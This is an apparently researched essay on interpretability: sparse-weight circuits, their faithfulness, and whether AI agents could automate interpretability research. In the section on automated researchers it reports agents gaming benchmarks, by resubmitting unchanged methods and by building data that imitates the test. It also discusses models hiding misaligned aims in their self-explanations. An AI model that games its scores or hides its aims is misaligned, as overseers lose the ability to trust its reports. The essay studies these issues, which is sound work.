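After each training update, the researchers keep the weights furthest from zero in every table and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would leave 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The model starts out dense, and they gradually lower the share of weights they keep, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also restrict activations, but much more mildly, so that about a quarter can be nonzero wherever one part of the model passes numbers to another.

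A neuron needs 50 weights to read a feature spread across 50 coordinates of the residual stream, but only one weight to read a feature that has a coordinate to itself. Limiting the number of nonzero weights should therefore favor the second arrangement. That arrangement requires more coordinates, so the researchers make the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, and all of them were trained on Python code written by other OpenAI models. The researchers left one part dense, a table that adjusts each prediction based only on the most recent token. The table is easy to interpret, and it stores which tokens often follow each other so that the sparse weights don't have to.

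### Circuits 16 times smaller

To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They gave each node an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep the error low while leaving few nodes on. Each switched-off node was held at its average activation over all the training text, the stricter of the two averages Gao compares in his essay. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which a circuit reaches if it always gives the right answer a probability of 86 per cent.

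Each node is a single neuron, attention head channel, or residual stream coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to. Each edge is one nonzero weight. By contrast, the nodes in GPT-2 small's circuit for "Mary" sentences are whole attention heads, each of which contains many thousands of weights.

At any given level of error, the circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. The circuits were also necessary. When the researchers ablated only the nodes in a task's circuit, the model did much worse at that task.

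Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making a model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, which is encouraging for scaling the method up. Training on more text also improved the predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for the researchers to draw all of them. It works in two steps:

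1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

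Every step in this account is precise, and a reader can check it against a few weights. It is about as close as anyone has come to Olah's hope of reading a language model's behaviour directly from its parts.

But the circuit explains only what these parts do in one task. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. When the researchers looked at how the nodes behaved on all the training text, some had exactly the same meaning as in the task and others didn't. The researchers are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit from the weights without having the task in mind, but they didn't try.

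The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The third tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. Where the code defines the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token for its value. When the name appears again, a second head looks up the name and retrieves the type. The channels involved have 100 edges in total. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily work out this circuit without data from the task.

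### Counting brackets, and a predicted failure

The second circuit predicts whether a Python list ends with one closing bracket or two. It needs two if it is nested inside another list. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the text so far, which gives a measure of how deeply the list is nested. A second head compares this average with a threshold and makes two brackets more likely if the average is high enough.

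An average is a poor way of counting, because it also depends on how many other tokens there are. In a made-up example, an opening bracket counts as 1, any other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
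| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them. The model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and a stray bracket in a comment made it close a flat list with too many. They tested the long lists on the whole model as well as on the circuit, and the whole model's mistakes closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. They had used the explanation to predict an intact model's mistakes before seeing them, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than any ablation score.

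Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may well use the same kind of average, but the researchers didn't trace their mechanism, and they could have failed for some other reason.

The bracket circuit is much less tidy than the quotation-mark circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers left out 59 further channels and neurons, with another 1,217 edges, because these seemed to repeat or amplify what the main ones did. They then rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate for the omissions. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they tested one of these simplifications on ordinary training text. Setting a supposedly redundant signal to zero raised the loss by 0.004, but replacing it with a simple function of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the signal was mostly redundant.

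The team doesn't claim that its circuits would pass full causal scrubbing. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, so activations that supposedly mean the same thing aren't always interchangeable. In early experiments, replacing the nodes outside a circuit with values from random text hurt the circuit's performance much more than replacing them with averages. In the more complicated circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

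### The price of sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, a weight-sparse model of similar ability would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

Much of this is due to hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The chip usually has to multiply by zeros scattered irregularly through a table, because they don't form blocks it can skip. A regular pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights, can at best double the speed. Even a chip built for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, because any weight might have to be sent to any part of the chip.

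Training is also inefficient. To decide which weights to keep, the method computes an update for every weight, including those currently zero, and many neurons end up doing nothing. Gao and colleagues think better engineering could considerably reduce these inefficiencies, but they expect a large efficiency gap to remain. They write that it will be "infeasible" to fully interpret frontier models this way or to train interpretable ones from scratch.

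The team also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. The tasks were very easy, too. A circuit for a task that is difficult for a frontier model could be enormous when every edge is a single weight, even if it were as clean as the one for quotation marks.

In a forum post with the same title, the team calls the work "a very ambitious bet". The team would like to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and learn from them which patterns to look for in frontier models. This plan would work only if sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways. As preliminary evidence, the team reports that sparse and dense models do badly at predicting the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained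 from different random starting points. But this is weak evidence, because some tokens are hard to predict whatever method a model uses.

### Bridges to a dense model

The researchers also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translator, which they call a bridge, before each attention layer and each MLP. One half of a bridge turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones and the other half turns them back:

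sparse activations ≈ keep the largest of (table × dense activations)

dense activations ≈ another table × sparse activations

Accurate translation isn't enough, because two models could have similar activations and still use them differently. The researchers also ran hybrids, in which one model runs the first few layers and the other runs the rest, and trained the sparse model until the hybrids gave much the same output as the dense model alone. Each hybrid switches models only once, because a four-layer model has eight attention and MLP sublayers, each of which could come from either model, and training on all 256 combinations would have taken a lot of compute.

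If the bridges work, someone can find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues report two attempts. In the first, they gave a four-layer dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's node for the type of mark as if the string had begun with a single one. After translation, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a node that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model became more likely to write one, though the effect was weaker.

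They rightly call these results preliminary. Two hand-picked nodes in a tiny model had the expected effect, which shows that the bridges can find directions the dense model responds to. But researchers can often find such directions with two contrasting prompts, as Anthropic did when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. To support the ambitious programme, a bridge would have to show that the dense model computes its answer through the same steps as the sparse one, and nobody has shown this yet.

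The team suggests a less demanding use: training a bridged sparse model only on text about something important, such as deception or refusal. This would not explain the whole dense model, so it would suit pragmatists better.

### Does the circuit exist in the full model?

Jacob Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated the main experiment on two-layer models trained on simple stories. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, he reports that sparse models usually had smaller circuits and that these looked interpretable. But he also found good reasons to doubt that the circuits showed what the full models were doing.

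He first ran the search on a task that no sensible model would perform. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to continue with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. So the search can assemble a computation that the model never performs, although it needs more nodes to do so. Similarly, earlier researchers had found that switching off the right parts of a vision network with random weights made it fairly good at recognising images.

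Circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the full model, an attention head attended from the end of the sentence back to the name, as expected, but in the circuit for the same task it attended equally to every word. The head could still do the task because its only remaining nodes responded almost exclusively to names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

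Drori's last test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him", meaning Leo. In all the sentences he used to find the circuit, the two people were of opposite sexes, so two different rules gave the right answer:

| Names | Right answer | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
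| Rita, Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo, Alex | him | him | her |

The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that was accurate enough on the original sentences. Many of these circuits used only the second rule and failed almost completely on sentences like the last one. A researcher who ran the search only once might therefore have published a convincing but false explanation of the model.

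One reason is the LayerNorm effect that also causes some self-repair. With most nodes removed, the final LayerNorm amplifies whatever is left, so a few nodes that each contributed a little to the right answer can seem to be enough on their own. When Drori fixed LayerNorm's divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the divisors doesn't fully solve the problem.

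Drori's results don't carry over directly to Gao and colleagues' work, because he set the missing nodes to zero instead of to their average values. He chose zero because it made the circuits smaller, but now thinks averages might have been more faithful, even though the circuit for "he" and "she" would have grown to about 100 nodes. A commenter was surprised that zero gave smaller circuits, having usually found the opposite, but called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp". Gao and colleagues had also tested their bracket explanation on the unpruned model, which is the kind of check that Drori's circuits failed. But they reported no comparable prediction for most of the 20 tasks, and the figure of 16 comes from the automatic search.

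Drori says his results count against the search, not against sparse training. The commenter who warned that the effects of removing many parts can cancel out suggested a better search, in which an opponent chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate. Suppose two of these nodes add 3 and −3 to the right answer's lead. Ablating both changes nothing, so the circuit looks complete. An opponent would ablate only the first, the lead would drop by 3, and the researcher would learn that the circuit was missing something. The opponent needs restrictions, such as making the same choice for a whole batch of text, or it could exploit random noise to make even a faithful circuit fail.

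Drori would like someone to check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the search has to find faithful ones. Until then, the figure of 16 compares the smallest circuits the search can assemble in each model, which may not be the ones the models use.

### One weight at a time

Studying what each weight does on ordinary text avoids the search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero MLP weights from four models and tried to describe when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules in Python, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

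To test a rule, they first measured how much worse the model got without the weight. They then let the weight work only where the rule applied, and afterwards only where it didn't:

recovery = share of the damage undone when the weight works only where the rule applies

inverse = share of the damage undone when it works only everywhere else

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0020. If the weight works only where the rule applies, the loss is 0.0002 above its original value, so the recovery is 90 per cent. If the weight works only elsewhere, the loss is 0.0018 above its original value, so the inverse is 10 per cent and the score is 0.9. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of all tokens. The second condition excludes rules such as "always", which would explain nothing.

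A rule can also fit one piece of text by luck. The strictest version of the test therefore uses ten further pieces of text and requires the average score to be reliably high:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new texts, strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
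| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of weights with a single short description as 12 to 31 per cent. That range matches none of these columns, and the paper doesn't explain where it comes from. The introduction mentions 20 to 30 per cent, but only for the weights that most affect sparse models' predictions. The strictest figures are the safest to use.

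Comparisons between sparse and dense models support the case for sparse training without relying on pruning. Drori's two models were trained on the same stories, and the share of interpretable weights was about six times as high in the sparse one. The comparison between OpenAI's model and Pythia is less informative because they were trained on different kinds of text.

However, 85 per cent of the working weights in the best model failed the test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivial to interpret, so the great majority of the model's parameters have an explanation. This is true but not very helpful, because in a model where 99 per cent of the weights are zero, one could "explain" 99 per cent of the parameters without understanding anything the model does.

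Some weights may have failed only because the rules were too crude. One weight helps prevent the model from closing a string too early. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Rules of this kind still can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the true share of interpretable weights could be higher. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

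Studying single weights can also reveal detail that is missed when studying whole neurons. One neuron in OpenAI's model appears simply to detect numbers, but its nine input weights have more specialised roles, including separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. However, a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does then or how it works with other weights. Someone could therefore have a good rule for every weight in a model and still not know how the model closes a string.

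### Pruning a trained model instead

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so it would be convenient to make one by deleting most of an ordinary model's weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tried this with DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang deleted 70 or 90 per cent of the weights, trained the model a little more to recover some of its accuracy, and looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced its decisions about each of 100 kinds of object.

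Zhang corrected for several of the problems Drori found. The circuits had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, so a circuit gained no advantage from using a better method than the model's. Zhang also stopped LayerNorm from amplifying the remaining signals and compared only circuits that matched their models equally well.

| Model | Nodes in an average circuit | Share of the model's remaining weights in the circuit |
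|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% of weights deleted | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% of weights deleted | 15.8% | 24.9% |

The circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights than before, but deleting 70 and 90 per cent of the weights at random would reduce the number in any part of the network by similar factors, about 3.3 and ten. The circuits had slightly more nodes than in the original, and individual neurons were no easier to interpret.

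Gao and colleagues also counted edges, so part of their figure of 16 may come simply from sparse models having fewer edges per node everywhere. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in all his sparse models on two of his three tasks, though he doesn't trust the search he used to find them.

Zhang suggests that a model trained with few weights can organise its computation around them, whereas deleting weights after training only removes parts of a computation that is already tangled. That would explain why the two approaches gave different results, but nobody has tested it by trying both on the same vision model.

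### Cheaper routes to sparsity

Sparse weight decomposition, which splits each table of weights in an existing model into two sparse ones, is the most direct attempt to save money. Yan and colleagues used 20.6 million tokens of text to convert GPT-2 small, and the result matched an equally sparse model trained from scratch on 2.9 billion tokens. The two models' circuits were of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit hurt the converted model's performance but hardly affected the model trained from scratch.

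The saving is real, but the comparison leaves out GPT-2's original training, which doesn't matter to someone who already has a model and wants to study it. The bigger limitation is that only about 68 per cent of the weights were zero, compared with up to 99.9 per cent in OpenAI's models. At 68 per cent, a neuron in a table with 2,048 inputs per neuron would still have about 650 of them, far too many to read like the quotation-mark circuit. Nobody has shown that the conversion would still work at the sparsity of OpenAI's models.

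Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, leave the weights dense and make attention sparse. They give each possible link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, and train an existing model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss within a set limit. Whenever the loss is below the limit, the pressure to close gates increases.

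Sparse attention worked on OLMo, a model with seven billion parameters. Only 0.44 per cent of its attention links remained active, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In GPT-2 the share was 0.22 per cent, so in a typical head most tokens receive nothing from any other token. Circuits needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Sparse attention also made it easier to tell which head was responsible for a link in an attribution graph, something Anthropic's method had done poorly.

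This simplifies the flow of information between tokens. The MLPs and the weights inside each attention head are as dense as before, so researchers still have to deal with superposition to find out what the information means. The reported circuit sizes may also be too favorable. Draye and colleagues tried replacing the missing parts with zeros and with averages, and reported whichever gave the smallest circuits. Drori's experience suggests that choosing a method this way may not give the most faithful circuits.

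## Whether automated research makes the goal reachable

Gao and colleagues took about a day to interpret each of their three circuits by hand. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that a large model may contain millions of circuits. At a day each, one million circuits would take one person about 4,000 years, or about 27 years for 150 full-time researchers, Ho's upper guess for the size of the whole field. So anyone who hopes to fully understand a large model is counting on AI to do most of the interpreting.

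### Amodei's dates

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, and he put dates on both sides of it:

| What he expected or aimed for | When |
|---|---|
| AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | As soon as 2026 or 2027 |
| Interpretability that reliably detects most problems in a model (Anthropic's goal) | By 2027 |
| An "MRI for AI" that can diagnose even very advanced models | Within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035 |

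None of these is a date for full understanding. Amodei describes a scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but he would use it as a check-up with a high probability of finding problems. That would satisfy pragmatists, but supporting Olah's claim about every possible situation would require more.

As of October 2026, Amodei's date for powerful AI looks less extravagant than it may have when he gave it, because Anthropic's agents already carry out some safety research by themselves, though only on narrow problems. Anthropic's own goal looks harder to meet. Barez and colleagues still say that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do, and nobody can show that a tool detects most problems without some idea of how many it misses. It is too early to judge Amodei's forecast for the MRI, but if he is right about both dates, powerful AI will arrive three to nine years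 before the MRI does.

### Language models that describe features

Researchers automated the labelling of features first. In 2023 Bills and colleagues gave a language model texts that strongly activated a neuron and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. A second model then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the team scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

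Anthropic similarly used AI to label the more than 30 million features it found in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

In this kind of work, people still choose the experiment, and the language model only looks for a pattern in the results. A description of when a neuron is active also doesn't explain what the neuron does for the rest of the network, a limitation shared by the rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained for single weights.

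### Agents that run experiments

More recent systems choose the experiments too. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already explained, including the one for "Mary". For each component, the agent studied the results so far, wrote three to five hypotheses and picked the next experiments, such as replacing a head's output with its output on a different prompt. It used its tools about 14 times per component.

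Its explanations often matched the published ones, but a language model that received one fixed batch of results and answered straight away did about as well. Some of the agreement may have come from memory, since Claude could list the heads in the "Mary" circuit, with their roles, without running anything. But its accuracy dropped clearly once random noise made up more than about 70 per cent of the results, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

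The published answers weren't always reliable either. Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but on ordinary text that token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Groups of heads chosen by experts scored better on this test than random groups, and the agent's groups scored in between on average. The test can show that two heads do the same job, but not what the job is.

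Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided published circuits by using 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs. One calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The agent received each circuit with some example inputs and outputs, and had to explain all 163 components and the task as a whole. It could try up to three hypotheses per component and was supposed to test each by intervening on the network. They also tested the agent on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

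| Model running the agent | Components given the right type | Tasks described correctly | Code that ran without error | Components of the Llama circuit explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The best agent gave one in five components the wrong type. There were only five types, and always choosing the most common type would have scored 44 per cent. The written descriptions of the components were worse, with a best average score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuits had only two components on average, and the agent didn't have to find them.

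Gemini described the artificial tasks best but was wrong about seven of the ten components in Llama, often because it mistook signals that accompany the right answer for causes of it. Ten components are a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an agent that does well on artificial circuits will do well on real ones.

The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, and most of their trouble came in testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half its code failed, while Claude wrote weaker tests that usually ran. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the model. Yet it described the tasks as accurately as the agent that followed the procedure, so someone grading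 only the descriptions couldn't have told which ones rested on evidence.

### Training a model to understand a model

These agents imitate human researchers. The forum post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from December 2025, instead proposes training an AI assistant directly on a task that it can do well only by learning how another model works inside. The task might be to predict the result of an intervention, or to find the neurons that switch a behaviour on or off. With more data and computing power, the assistant should get better at this, perhaps far better than any person.

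*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) is an early example. An encoder turns a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder uses this list to predict the text that comes next. The training examples all come from ordinary web text, so nobody has to label them. With further training, the decoder can answer a user's questions about the model. It receives only the list, so its answers have to depend on the concepts, which people can inspect. But the concepts' measured readability and coverage levelled off or fell unless the researchers added a term to the training loss that kept concepts in use.

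The post calls the approach ambitious because the assistant would, in the limit, understand the other model completely. People still wouldn't understand it themselves. They would get answers to their questions, which is a different goal from explaining everything a network computes in terms they can follow. Even if every answer were correct, they could miss a dangerous mechanism because they never thought to ask about it. ARC also accepts explanations that nobody can read, but it wants an algorithm to turn them into an estimate of risk. With the assistant, the explanation would be inside a second neural network, which somebody would then have to understand or trust.

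This training also seems unlikely to produce complete understanding. A mechanism that matters once in a billion tokens has almost no effect on how well an assistant predicts ordinary text. The assistant may also make the right prediction without learning how the original model makes it. If the list contains "Texas" and "capital", a decoder that knows some geography can predict "Austin" from those two words. Predicting the results of interventions would be a better training task, because the assistant would have to know what depends on what.

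The post suggests rewarding the assistant for making claims that people can test, or for how well people perform with its help, using another language model in place of the people. That would be useful, but an assistant trained this way might learn to satisfy that model rather than people.

A model can also learn to explain itself. Barez and colleagues warn that it may invent a plausible explanation, contradict itself when someone rephrases the question, or hide its aims if it is misaligned. They consider these explanations useful as leads but not as evidence that a model has no hidden goal. They also note that activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, have so far given auditing agents no clear advantage.

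### Success on problems with a score

Agents have done much better in another part of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small models. The agents worked for up to 48 hours on each fault and scored every attempt on several benchmarks. They reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks they had never seen. Experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven. The agents had an advantage, though, because they made about 150 scored attempts while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

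Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public benchmarks already measure them. They contrast these faults with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Explaining a whole network is more like those problems, because nobody has a reliable way to score a complete explanation.

The agents also mostly improved existing ideas. According to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, 98 per cent of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods didn't generalise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4 per cent). For example, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark.

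Gao's plan for an interpretable GPT-1 is well suited to agents like these, because he wants to design good metrics and then keep improving scores on them. But every method still scores zero on his strictest tests, so an agent couldn't use them to tell whether it was making progress, and weaker tests have loopholes. Drori's automatic search, for example, found a circuit for a task his model never performs. An agent with 150 attempts would probably find more such loopholes than a person would.

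### Checks, trust and missing ideas

More labour helps most when checking an explanation is much easier than finding one. This is sometimes already the case. For example, explanations of transformers that pick the largest of four numbers have come with proofs, and if a proof is valid, it doesn't matter whether a person or an untrustworthy AI wrote the explanation. But explanations of large models have no such proofs, and less demanding tests can miss rare mechanisms.

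Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts should check a random sample of automated explanations, perhaps 5 per cent. This would give a good estimate of how often the explanations are wrong, but it would have a 95 per cent chance of missing a single wrong description that conceals a dangerous mechanism. With ten million features, people would also have to check 500,000 descriptions. Automated mistakes may be less independent than human ones, because a model may make the same mistake on every feature of a given kind.

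Even AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could cause this problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets aside sabotage and argues that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks can contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers who miss these errors may confidently deploy a dangerous model, whereas they would know they had no solution if the research had simply failed.

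The field may also need new ideas more than it needs extra labour. Researchers still can't fully explain ARC's 432-parameter network, although one person could look at every weight. Turner and colleagues lacked the right units to describe even a tiny language model. Agents may come up with new ideas, but so far they have mainly refined ones that people had already published.

### The argument from time

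Automation will probably speed up the rest of AI research too. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most work on making AI more capable will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities work has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a very uncertain model, but the results on scored and unscored problems suggest the same pattern.

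Suppose that, at today's pace, powerful AI is two years away and a sufficient understanding of it is eight. If automation makes both kinds of research ten times faster, powerful AI takes about two and a half months and understanding it takes nearly ten. Powerful AI still arrives first, and interpretability would need to speed up four times as much as the rest of AI research to finish at the same time. But the gap shrinks from six years to about seven months. Amodei hopes that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. That could be enough time to close a seven-month gap, but not a six-year one, if developers were willing to wait.

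The prospect of automated research gives advocates of ambitious work a reason to start now. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* expects that AI may do much of the work and thinks research today could prepare for it. People could decide what counts as a good explanation, build tests that are hard to cheat, and leave AI to search for explanations that pass. *We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP* warns that later systems will make almost all such preparation obsolete, but still considers a head start of a few months or years worthwhile. The warning seems most relevant to software that guides today's agents through an experiment, since a sound definition of a good explanation should last longer.

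People who expect powerful AI very soon can reply, with good reason, that the first systems able to do this research will arrive before anyone fully understands them. Developers will then have to use probes, steering and behavioural tests to decide whether to trust those systems. Improving those tools is therefore urgent even for someone whose final goal is full understanding.

But agents can already take over practical tasks with clear scores. If agents improve the probes, human researchers may be more useful working out how to tell a true explanation from one that merely passes the tests. That is a reason to keep some people on the ambitious programme even if time is short, although they would have to make progress before developers start relying on explanations that nobody knows how to check.
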